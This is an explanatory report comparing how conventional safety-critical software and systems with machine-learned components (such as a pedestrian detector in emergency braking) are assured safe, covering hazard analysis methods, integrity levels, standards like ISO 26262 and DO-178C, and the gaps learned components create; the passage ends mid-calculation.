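# Safety assurance of autonomous systems with machine learning compared with conventional safety-critical systems

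## What is being compared, and what does safety assurance mean?

Safety assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. It matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure or misbehaviour can kill, injure or cause severe damage. Examples include aircraft, railway signalling, reactor controls and radiation therapy machines. Engineers have run such systems on computers for decades, with very good results, by writing the software as explicit code that follows written requirements. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

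Developers now also use machine learning in machines that move among people, such as driverless cars and mobile robots. Some of their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Comparing these machines with conventional safety-critical systems means comparing how engineers look for hazards, what evidence they gather and how authorities give approval. It also means asking whether one method of finding hazards can serve both. The main candidate is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts examine the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of a system.

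### Harm, hazard and risk

The National Academies adapted their basic terms from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a dangerous event then happens, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm.

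Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk is the level a society accepts in a given context. A safe product therefore still carries some risk. ISO/IEC advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers may take "safety" as a promise that there is no risk. The National Academies point out that the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial and military use, and that the Wright brothers accepted more risk than any airline passenger would today.

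The meaning of "hazard" varies between sources. ISO/IEC define it as a "potential source of harm", which covers a battery, a wet floor or any moving car. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper on automated driving, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) work through a case in which the hazard is the potential injury of a pedestrian. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, wrote a glossary called *Risk Lexicon* because so many definitions of risk, hazard and harm are in use.

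From here on, a hazard is a system state that leads to harm under some worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings. For example, a car is in a hazardous state if it is approaching a pedestrian and no longer has enough distance to stop. The pedestrian may still jump clear, but the car's designers can't control that. They have some control over the car's speed and distance, so defining a hazard by the system's own state is more useful to them.

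### Being safe and being assured

Nolte and colleagues use the standard definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim is or will be true. Assurance concerns what people have good reason to believe about a system's safety, while safety itself is a fact about the system in its surroundings, so a system can have one without the other. A new driverless shuttle might be extremely safe on its first morning of service, although nobody yet has the evidence to say so. An extensively tested machine can still injure someone if the tests left out the situation that mattered.

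Engineers divide much of the checking into verification and validation. In verification, they check whether they built what the requirements describe. In validation, they check whether a product that meets those requirements does what people need in the place where they will use it. Suppose a requirement gives a level-crossing barrier eight seconds to close after a signal. A barrier that closes in seven seconds passes verification, but if trains arrive six seconds after the signal, it fails validation because the requirement allows too much time.

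Machine-learning developers use "validation" differently, to mean comparing candidate models on a separate set of data during development. The European Union's AI Act follows their usage, requiring "training, validation and testing data sets" for high-risk systems that learn from data. Below, "validation" has the engineers' meaning unless it appears next to "data".

Certification is a formal decision, by a public authority or an independent body, that a product meets a stated set of requirements. The certifier usually relies on evidence that someone else has produced. A developer can present that evidence in a safety case. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use in one stated setting. A safety case for a humanoid robot lifting boxes in a factory does not cover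 the same robot helping residents in a care home, because the hazards and precautions differ. The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles of June 2026 are built around a safety case, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026).

### How a learned component is made

To build a component that finds pedestrians in camera images, developers first collect images, and people mark every pedestrian in them. These marks are called labels. The developers then choose a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For images this is usually a neural network, a function made of many layers of simple calculations. The network takes an image and outputs a list of places where a pedestrian appears to be.

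Next they choose a loss function, which puts a number on the network's errors: a pedestrian missed, an object given the wrong class, a position slightly off. Training is then a search for parameter values θ that make the average loss over N labelled images small:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its labels, f(xᵢ; θ) the network's output and L the loss. An algorithm goes through the images repeatedly and adjusts the parameters slightly each time. There may be millions or billions of parameters. The developers eventually stop training, freeze the parameters and measure the error on test images that were not used in training. They need unseen images because a network can do well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities.

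The search rarely brings the loss down to zero. The National Academies note that even reaching zero does not guarantee zero loss on the images that arrive after release. Mathematicians have proved bounds on the error for new data, but the proofs assume conditions that do not hold in practice.

Some systems learn without labels. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also describe reinforcement learning, in which a robot arm, for instance, learns to grasp objects by trial, error and reward, and self-supervised learning, in which a network predicts missing parts of its input, such as blanked-out pixels. The pedestrian detector is the simpler case and the most relevant to what follows.

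Learned components differ from conventional software in what people write. A programmer who writes a braking rule specifies the behaviour directly, and a reviewer can find the line that causes the car to brake. For a learned component, people write the training program, pick the examples and choose the loss, but nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The part that tells a pedestrian from a lamp post is a long list of numbers set by training. There is also plenty of ordinary code, in the training program and in the software that runs the finished model, and it can contain ordinary bugs.

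"Learned component" below means a model that developers trained before release and that stays fixed in use, unless stated otherwise. This excludes systems that keep learning while they operate. Nolte and colleagues set these aside as "a whole additional category of challenges", and including them would confuse the comparison. A retrained model that a manufacturer sends out as an update counts as a new fixed model.

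### Autonomous and learned are different properties

An autonomous system senses, decides and acts without continuous human control. This definition describes what a system does and applies however it was built. In its guidelines, the European Commission likewise relates autonomy to a system's ability to interact with its surroundings, whether it uses machine learning or another technique.

London's Docklands Light Railway runs driverless trains without machine learning. McDermid and colleagues cite it as a long-standing autonomous system with a good safety record. Much of that record is due to the railway's surroundings, where physical barriers restrict people's access to the tracks and a signalling system controls where trains may go.

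Conversely, a system can use machine learning and have very little autonomy. An example is a diagnostic system trained on expert-labelled medical images that only marks suspicious areas on a scan and leaves the decision to a doctor. It can still be safety-critical, since a doctor who relies on it may overlook what it failed to mark. An advisory system can also easily become autonomous. According to the European Commission, a recommendation that humans evaluate becomes a decision once the system applies it automatically. A pedestrian detector that sounds a buzzer for the driver becomes part of an autonomous function when somebody connects its output to the brakes, even if its parameters stay the same.

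Driverless cars are autonomous and use machine learning, which is probably why people don't distinguish the two. Each brings its own difficulty. McDermid and colleagues consider the most fundamental one to be that a machine makes decisions without a human's understanding of the world, in surroundings too varied to list in advance. They rank machine learning second, though they call it "very important". If they are right, some of the difficulty of assuring driverless cars would remain even if engineers wrote all the software by hand.

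### What counts as an AI system

Standards and laws define "AI system" differently, and the definition determines which rules a developer has to follow. The AI Act covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Nolte and colleagues call this definition "extremely broad and partially blurry", because one could describe any sufficiently complex set of rules as inferring something from its input. They similarly criticize ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms, whose definition covers systems that generate outputs for "human-defined objectives".

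The European Commission's non-binding guidelines address part of the criticism. They exclude software that only executes rules defined by people, as well as linear and logistic regression, methods that fit a simple formula to data, on the ground that these do not go beyond "basic data processing". Excluding regression may be sensible for a market regulation, but it is an odd exclusion for safety, since a formula fitted to bad data can also trigger the brakes at the wrong moment. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change its definition of an AI system.

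The standards body ISO defines an AI system differently in *Road vehicles* (2024), its specification for AI in cars (ISO/PAS 8800). It defines an AI system as one that uses at least one AI model, and says an AI model produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The table applies the three definitions to four kinds of software.

| Definition | Hand-written braking rule | Regression fitted to data | Expert system reasoning over encoded knowledge | Trained pedestrian detector |
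|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, as the European Commission reads it | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| ISO/IEC 22989, as Nolte and colleagues read it | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| ISO/PAS 8800, as Nolte and colleagues read it | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside |

This report uses the ISO/PAS 8800 definition of "AI system" because it is narrower than those in the Act and ISO/IEC 22989, and because it separates behaviour that people fully specified from behaviour they did not, which is the distinction that matters for assurance. The definition also covers some expert systems that learn nothing from data, so "AI system" is slightly broader than "system with a learned component". The wording may change, since ISO's *Road Vehicles* (8800-1), the first part of a planned series, will set out the vocabulary again.

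### Why safety belongs to the whole system

Strictly speaking, a pedestrian detector cannot be safe in itself, because the harm its errors cause depends on how and where it is used. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred is harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but the same detector, with the same parameters, may contribute to a death when used in a car. Whether it does depends on the car's speed, the brakes, the driver and the street.

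A system can also be unsafe even when each component meets its specification. If a brake maker meets a specification for wet roads and a programmer meets one written for dry roads, the car may still stop too late. The National Academies therefore treat determining whether a combination of different kinds of components is safe overall as a major part of verification and validation.

This is why engineers start from harm at the level of the vehicle or plant and work inwards. They identify the hazards of the whole system, derive requirements for each part, and set an integrity level that fixes how rigorously each part must be developed. ISO follows this order in ISO/PAS 8800, which leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle level and addresses the AI parts afterwards. The European Union's amended definition of a "safety component" likewise depends on a component's role in a product or on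 the danger its failure would create. Engineers who examine a detector on its own can establish only that it meets certain requirements. How to derive a required detection rate from a safety goal for the car is much less settled, and Nolte and colleagues support a call for more research on that step.

### The braking example

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not done enough to prevent it. The comparison uses two imaginary versions of this function. Both have a forward-facing sensor, a computer that decides whether to brake, a brake controller that turns the computer's command into pressure at the wheels, and sensors that measure the car's speed. In both, the driver steers and brakes as usual and can override the function by pressing hard on the accelerator.

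Version A uses radar and a written distance rule. The radar measures the distance d to the nearest object ahead and the speed v at which the gap is closing. The code commands full braking when

d ≤ v·t + v²/(2a)

where t is the delay before the brakes take hold and a is the deceleration they can achieve. The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay and the second is the distance it needs to stop. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, illustrative figures for a dry road, a car closing at 50 kilometres per hour begins to brake about 15 metres from the object.

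Version B uses a camera and a pedestrian detector, which is a neural network with fixed parameters, trained on labelled street images. For each image, the detector produces a set of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly its contents resemble a pedestrian. Hand-written code discards the boxes below a chosen score and estimates distance and closing speed from the position and growth of the remaining boxes across successive images. It then applies the same inequality as version A. The detector is the only learned part of version B, and the rest is conventional.

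The two versions are equally autonomous because each brakes for a second or two without the driver's confirmation. They differ in the sensor and in the step that uses its signal to detect an object ahead. Under the ISO/PAS 8800 definition, only version B contains an AI system.

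## How is conventional safety-critical software shown to be safe?

Engineers argue that conventional software is safe with a chain of documents that links the hazards of the whole system to requirements, code and tests. The National Academies list eight steps: hazard analysis, risk assessment, choice of safeguards, safety requirements, design, verification and validation, maintenance, and certification. Version A of the braking function, which uses radar and a written distance rule, is simple enough to follow through most of these steps.

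### Looking for hazards

One of the oldest ways to search for hazards is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers at the British company ICI developed in the 1960s for chemical plants. A team writes down what each part of a design is meant to do, then applies a list of guide words, each of which suggests a way the part could deviate from that intention. The team discusses what could cause each deviation, what would follow and which safeguards exist, and notes what still needs doing. The method is now used well beyond the chemical industry, and IEC's international guide to it, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), includes an example on automatic train protection.

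Applied to version A's brake command, the guide words might produce this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | No command although an object is too close | The car hits the object |
| More | Full braking on a clear road | A car behind hits this one |
| Less | Weaker braking than the situation needs | The car hits the object at lower speed |
| Part of | Pressure reaches the wheels on one side only | The car swerves |
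| Late | The command comes half a second late | At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 7 metres further before braking |

The guide words are only prompts. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that teams that pick deviations from a standard set by rote will probably miss important ones. A HAZOP also needs a clear statement of what the design should do, because deviations are defined against it. Such a statement is easy to write for a brake command.

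### Rating the risk

The team then decides how much effort to put into each hazard. Car makers use ISO 26262, a standard for functional safety, which means avoiding harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. They rate each hazard in a particular driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often cars are in that situation. Controllability (C0 to C3) is how likely the driver or other people are to avoid the harm.

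The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. ISO sets out the combinations in a table, but adding the ratings gives the same answer when each is at least 1. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose version A brakes fully on a clear motorway while another car is close behind. The collision could kill someone, so the severity is S3. If cars spend between 1 and 10 per cent of their operating time in that situation, the exposure is E3. The driver behind has very little time to react, and if fewer than nine in ten drivers would avoid a crash, the controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 9, so the hazard is rated ASIL C.

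Each of these ratings involves judgement. An analyst who puts the exposure above 10 per cent arrives at ASIL D, and one who thinks at least nine in ten drivers would cope arrives at ASIL B. The rating measures how much a malfunction adds to the risk of driving, so failing to brake for a real obstacle may well get a lower rating than braking for nothing, because the driver can still brake.

### From hazard to requirement

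For each hazard, engineers write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard unless an object is within braking distance". The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, and the requirements that engineers derive from the goal usually inherit it too. For example, one requirement might be that the software commands full braking only after three successive radar readings agree.

Even a small requirement like this can interfere with another one. If the radar takes twenty readings a second, waiting for the third adds a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.4 metres. Someone has to notice this and include the wait in the delay t of the distance rule. Traceability helps by giving each requirement an identifier and recording which goal it came from, which code implements it and which tests check it. When an engineer changes the number of readings, the records show what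 needs to be checked again.

### Analysing the design

Once engineers have a design, they use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list each component, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure on the system. Version A's radar could stop sending data, report a fixed long distance or report a fixed short one. The computer can easily detect missing data and switch the function off with a warning. A fixed long distance would keep the car from braking when it should, and a fixed short one would make it brake unnecessarily.

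FMEA can also be used to estimate failure probabilities. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) analyse a system of two parallel amplifiers, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³. In 90 per cent of failures the amplifier goes "open", which is harmless because the other keeps working. Another 5 per cent are short circuits, which disable the whole system. The last 5 per cent are a mixture that they cautiously count as equally harmful. Adding up the harmful failures gives a system failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the figure obtained by assuming that every amplifier failure disables the system.

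FMEA's weakness is that analysts consider one fault at a time. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that the exercise becomes "completely futile" if it turns into filling out forms.

In fault tree analysis, analysts pick one unwanted event, the "top event", and work backwards through its causes. They join the causes with AND gates, where all of them must occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough. They then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic faults that cause the top event.

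Say the designers of version A have added a second radar and computer, so that there are two independent channels and either can command the brakes. Both rely on a single actuator that produces the pressure. The top event is "no braking when needed", and the probabilities are for one occasion on which the car needs to brake. Each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and the actuator with probability 10⁻⁶. The tree has an OR gate at the top, with the actuator on one side and an AND gate for the two channels on the other. There are two minimal cut sets: the actuator alone, and both channels together. For small probabilities, analysts simply add the cut sets:

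P(no braking) ≈ 10⁻⁶ + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴) = 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁶

The actuator accounts for 99 per cent of the total. Making each channel ten times more reliable would lower the total by less than 1 per cent, whereas making the actuator twice as reliable would nearly halve it. Such comparisons make fault trees useful even to engineers who don't trust the exact numbers. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, often only 10 to 20 per cent of the basic events contribute significantly to the top event.

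The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the channels fail independently. If 1 per cent of channel failures have a cause that disables both, such as ice over the two radars, that adds 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, and the total roughly doubles. A fault tree also covers only its own top event. In the tree for "braking on a clear road", the two channels sit under an OR gate because either can trigger the brakes. Adding the second channel therefore protects against missed braking but roughly doubles the chance of false braking.

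Early in the Apollo programme, the estimated probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was unacceptably low. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis, and it relied on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and similar methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### Why software gets a process instead of a failure rate

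The probabilities in the tree describe random hardware faults. Engineers can't predict when a particular actuator will wear out, a solder joint will crack or a memory chip will lose bits, but they can estimate how often such faults occur from large numbers of similar parts. A mistake in the distance rule is a systematic fault. It is present from the first day in every car with that version of the software, and it causes the same error whenever the same conditions recur. Two channels that run the same faulty code will fail together, so the AND gate gives no protection.

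Testing is also less informative for software than for physical structures. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) attributes this to software's lack of continuity. If a beam holds 10 tonnes and 12 tonnes, it will hold 11, but a program that gives the right answer for inputs of 10 and 12 can still crash on 11.

Some reliability specialists assign failure rates to software. They accept that the fault itself isn't random, but nobody knows when an input will trigger it, and they consider that enough to treat the failures as random. The main standards instead mostly control how people write and check software, with more rigour where more is at stake. But engineers typically specify the integrity of a whole system, including its software, in numbers such as failure rates, as Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) observe in *Software safety*. For ASIL D, ISO 26262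 gives a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour, but no corresponding figure for software.

### Code and tests

Programmers working on version A would use a restricted form of a programming language that leaves out the features that most often cause trouble. Colleagues would review the code, and analysis tools would search it for errors such as division by zero. Testers would check each unit, then the units together, then the software on its real hardware, and finally the car.

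Engineers derive test cases from the requirements. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests run. Code that no test has run points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires more thorough testing for software whose failure would be more serious. It assigns software to Level A if a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft, and so on down to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

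In version A, the code brakes if an object is too close AND the driver is not overriding the function. Three tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | Object too close | No override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | Do not brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | Do not brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the distance, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the override. Engineers don't need to test the fourth combination, an override with no object nearby. For a decision with ten conditions, they usually need about 11 tests instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations.

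The extra test can catch mistakes that the other two miss. If the programmer typed OR instead of AND, the car would brake on an empty road whenever the driver was not overriding the system. A tester who checks only that the decision can be both true and false could use test 1 and the fourth combination, and the faulty code would pass both. It would fail test 2.

Finally, people who did not do the work examine it. At the higher levels of DO-178C, someone other than the author must carry out many of the checks. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 calls for a safety assessor who is independent of the department that developed the product.

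### Three standards compared

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. IEC 61508 mainly covers equipment that protects against a danger from another source, and its Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) depend on how much protection is needed. Suppose a vessel in a chemical plant would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴. This is within the SIL 3 range of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.

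| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | Industrial control and protection | Road vehicles | Aircraft software |
| Levels, least to most demanding | SIL 1 to 4 | ASIL A to D | Level E to A |
| What sets the level | Risk reduction required | Severity, exposure and controllability | Worst effect of a failure on the aircraft |
| MC/DC | Highly recommended at SIL 4 | Highly recommended at ASIL D | Required at Level A |

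The levels are not interchangeable, because they are based on different criteria. An ASIL takes account of what a driver can do to avoid harm, which has no equivalent in a DO-178C level. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 contain long tables of recommended techniques for each level, whereas DO-178C mostly lists objectives that developers must meet and evidence they must produce.

### The 4+1 principles

Despite these differences, the standards share core principles. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly) identifies four, plus a fifth that determines how strictly engineers should apply the others. The table pairs each principle with measures engineers commonly use to meet it.

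| Principle | Usual measures |
|---|---|
| 1. Requirements address the ways software can contribute to system hazards | HAZOP and fault trees for the system, then requirements against specific failures |
| 2. Requirements keep their intent as engineers break them down | Traceability, with review and validation at each level |
| 3. The software satisfies its requirements | Tests, expert review, static analysis, mathematical proof |
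| 4. Engineers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the design or coding introduces | Failure analysis of the software design, coding rules, deliberate fault injection |
| 4+1. Confidence matches the software's contribution to risk | Integrity levels, independent checks, several kinds of evidence |

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the first principle with infusion pumps that registered one key press as several, so that a nurse who entered 10 millilitres per hour might get 100. A requirement that one press must never count twice is specific enough to implement and test, whereas a general demand for correct software does little to prevent the error.

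The example for the second principle is an Airbus A320 that ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993, killing two people. The original requirement, that certain braking devices must not deploy in the air, was sound. The engineers had translated "on the ground" into conditions about the weight on both main landing gears and the speed of the wheels. The aircraft touched down banked to one side on a very wet runway, so neither condition held and the software did not deploy the devices, as its detailed requirements specified.

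The fourth principle covers faults that were not in the requirements. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth began to give contradictory warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But restarting the unit cleared the record of the failure. When the backup failed too, the software went back to the broken accelerometer. The crew disengaged the autopilot and returned safely.

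For the last principle, Hawkins and colleagues compare two computers. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer has no backup, so it needed the highest level of assurance, including triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the computerized reactor protection system has an independent hard-wired backup. Engineers could therefore accept less evidence for the software, even though the danger was at least as great.

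Hawkins and colleagues find that the third principle is central to all the standards, while hazard analysis of the software itself, which the fourth requires, gets the least attention. They also think that traceability records tend to show which requirement came from which, but not why. At Warsaw, complete traceability records would not have revealed the problem unless somebody had also asked whether those conditions meant that the aircraft was on the ground.

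### Is a good process evidence of safe software?

The weak step in this argument is inferring that software will almost never fail dangerously because its developers did everything required at its level. The National Research Council concluded in 2007 that there is "no established universal correlation between process and dependability". Manufacturers can judge a production process by sampling the thousands of identical items it produces, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice, so one good program is little evidence that the next will be good.

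In work cited by the National Research Council, Andy German and Gavin Mooney compared aircraft software certified to Level A of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, with software certified to the less strict Level B. They found no discernible difference in the remaining anomalies, many of which were serious and safety-related. The main difference between the two levels was that Level A required MC/DC testing. In a survey the Council also cites, 59 per cent of respondents said MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors, 12 per cent said it never did, and 75 per cent considered its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive.

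Levels A and B are adjacent, and both are far stricter than ordinary commercial practice, so the comparison mostly tests what the last increment adds and does not show that the process is useless. MC/DC may also force developers to write better tests and simpler decisions, a benefit that would not show up in a count of errors found. Still, the findings weaken the case for treating a Level A certificate as evidence of a lower failure rate than a Level B one.

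Avionics software has failed remarkably rarely in service, and many people in the field credit DO-178B. The National Research Council accepts that the record is excellent, but not necessarily that the standard explains it. It suggests that the standard may work partly through culture, because people who know that lives depend on their code, and who must justify every step, become careful and learn to value criticism. If so, a company that copied the paperwork without the culture would not get the same results.

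Service experience can support a number, under certain assumptions. Suppose software has N faults at release, and engineers correctly repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes λ failures per hour goes unnoticed for T hours with probability e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is λe^(−λT). This is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). The expected failure rate of the whole program is therefore at most

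N / (eT)

With 20 faults and 10 million hours of use across a fleet, the bound on the failure rate is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A good development process lowers the bound by keeping the number of faults small. But that number has to be estimated, and the bound assumes that the conditions of use stay the same. It is also of little help in approving a new system, because the hours accumulate only after release.

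The other defence is that engineers know what kinds of mistakes people make when they write software, such as leaving out a case, confusing AND with OR, letting a number overflow or reading a value before setting it. Each activity in the process targets some of these mistakes. Reviews catch omitted cases, static analysis catches overflows, and MC/DC catches many logic errors. This gives a reason to expect the process to work, even without a measured correlation. The argument carries over poorly to a learned component because people did not write its behaviour line by line.

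Even for conventional software, the safety argument is stronger for coding than for requirements. The National Research Council cites a study of fatal accidents in which bugs in the code accounted for only 3 per cent of the failures caused by developers' mistakes. Most problems arose when people worked out what the software should do. The figure may be low partly because the process removes bugs well, but it also means that much of the checking happens at the stage where the fewest fatal mistakes originate.

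The Council proposed instead to judge the evidence about the product itself. Developers would state exactly which properties they claim and under what assumptions, and support each claim with tests and analysis. *Software Safety Arguments* similarly proposes organizing evidence largely independently of the development process. The Council gave process a more modest role but still considered it essential, because without careful records and version control, nobody can be sure that the software in the car is the software the engineers tested.

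## What changes when part of the system is learned from data?

In version B of the braking function, a camera and a trained pedestrian detector replace the radar, and the rest is ordinary code. Engineers can still trace, review and test that code, but they lack much of the usual evidence for the detector. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) describe gaps that engineers need to close before autonomous AI-based systems can reach integrity comparable to that of conventional ones, and look for their causes in the uncertainty of the safety arguments. The 4+1 principles of Hawkins and colleagues help locate these gaps, because a learned component makes each principle harder to satisfy.

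### Requirements made of examples

Under the first principle, engineers write requirements that address the ways software can contribute to hazards. They can still do this at a high level. Version B contributes to a collision if the detector misses a pedestrian, so they can write "detect all pedestrians within 40 metres" and trace it to the hazard. However, it is hard to define "pedestrian" precisely.

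Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to define a pedestrian. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very likely a pedestrian, but this rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Anything 8 feet tall or more is very likely not a pedestrian, but most shorter objects aren't pedestrians either. The first rule also depends on "leg" and "arm", which are just as hard to define in pixels. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" is much easier to meet, because engineers can use radar or laser sensors and ordinary signal processing. Salay and Czarnecki would therefore require conventional programming wherever engineers can specify a requirement completely. This advice doesn't help when a car must choose which of two obstacles to hit, because the car has to know which one is a person.

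Developers specify the harder requirement with examples. A rule covers an unlimited number of cases, but a labelled image gives the right answer for only one. The National Academies point out that data will always be an incomplete specification, because nobody can collect every possible input. Engineers therefore have to assume that the detector behaves smoothly, so that an image "between" two training images gets an answer between their labels. They can assume smooth behaviour in a loaded beam, but neural networks do not reliably behave this way. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a network that rates an object as 83 per cent likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and 26 per cent in the next, although a person could see no difference.

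Salay and Czarnecki suggest that engineers at least write down the strongest partial specification they can. For example, moving the whole scene one pixel to the right should not change whether it contains a pedestrian. Developers can use such rules to train and test the model and to check its outputs on the road. Developers would also specify what the dataset must contain. A detector that meets all these requirements could still miss some pedestrians, such as a man in a dark coat.

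### The semantic gap

The second principle is that engineers preserve the intent of requirements as they break them down. Burton and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they specify the "semantic gap". They attribute it to surroundings that are too complex and changeable to describe, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

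Conventional software can also have a semantic gap, as the Airbus software at Warsaw did, but anyone could read its detailed requirements and work out what had gone wrong. The gap can be much harder to see in a learned component. The National Academies describe a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Training favours any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not the developers intended the system to use it. If most of the pedestrians in version B's training images are on zebra crossings, the detector may come to depend on the stripes, and a reviewer would not find that dependence in the requirements or the code.

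Labels can also fail to reflect what the system is intended to do. Someone has to decide whether a person on a scooter is a pedestrian, and whether to mark a child when only the top of the head shows above a parked car. If the people labelling the images settle such questions as they go, they are setting safety requirements, possibly without any safety engineer knowing.

Specialists in aviation, cars, machine learning and safety discussed these problems in April 2024 at Dagstuhl Seminar 24151. The seminar report, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), identifies a break in traceability between requirements and data. An engineer can link the requirement "recognise wheelchair users" to a batch of images that show them. Linking those images to particular parameters is harder, because training adjusts the same parameters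 in response to all the other images.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning spares developers the work of specifying the system's behaviour, but that they then have to demonstrate that the network learned the behaviour they intended.

### Tests without useful coverage

The third principle is that software satisfies its requirements, and engineers mostly use tests, reviews, static analysis and proofs to meet it. They judge the tests of conventional code partly by structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests execute. The code of a typical neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, nearly all of which run for every image. A single photograph of an empty road could therefore execute almost every statement without testing whether the detector finds people.

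Researchers have tried measuring how many of a network's neurons (its small calculating units) the tests activate. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), tests that activate more neurons do not necessarily find more faults. The paper proposes measuring which objects, relations and hazardous interactions the tests include, such as a child stepping out from behind a bus. This measure is more meaningful, but someone must first decide which objects and relations matter, so the problem of specifying requirements remains.

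Proofs are similarly limited. They can show that certain small changes to an image will not alter a network's output, but the National Academies report that these methods do not scale to large networks and that it is unclear how to formally specify that an image contains a car. Verification therefore has to rely on testing.

Testers also need an "oracle", a way of deciding whether an output is correct. For version A, the distance rule gives the right answer for any distance and speed. For version B, somebody has to label every test image, and even then a count of errors is a poor measure of danger. If the detector misses a pedestrian once at 60 metres, it will get many more images before the car has to brake. Missing the same pedestrian in every image once the car is within 20 metres could be fatal. Troubitsyna and colleagues want pass criteria that account for severity, and metrics tied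 to particular requirements rather than to the component as a whole.

### Errors that nobody can list

The fourth principle requires engineers to find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the design or coding introduces. In conventional code, a fault is usually a specific error that a programmer can find and repair. The bound N/(eT) on the failure rate of software in service assumes N such faults, which engineers repair one by one. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 200 has no equivalent count of faults. Developers can list the test images in which it misses a pedestrian, but not the other images in which it would.

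Developers can retrain a detector on the images it missed, but this may cause new errors elsewhere. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, note that training can produce a different network from the same data. This makes it hard to debug a network or to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

An average error rate can also hide a concentrated danger. Suppose 2 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set use wheelchairs, and the detector misses 20 per cent of them but only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The overall miss rate is

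0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.005

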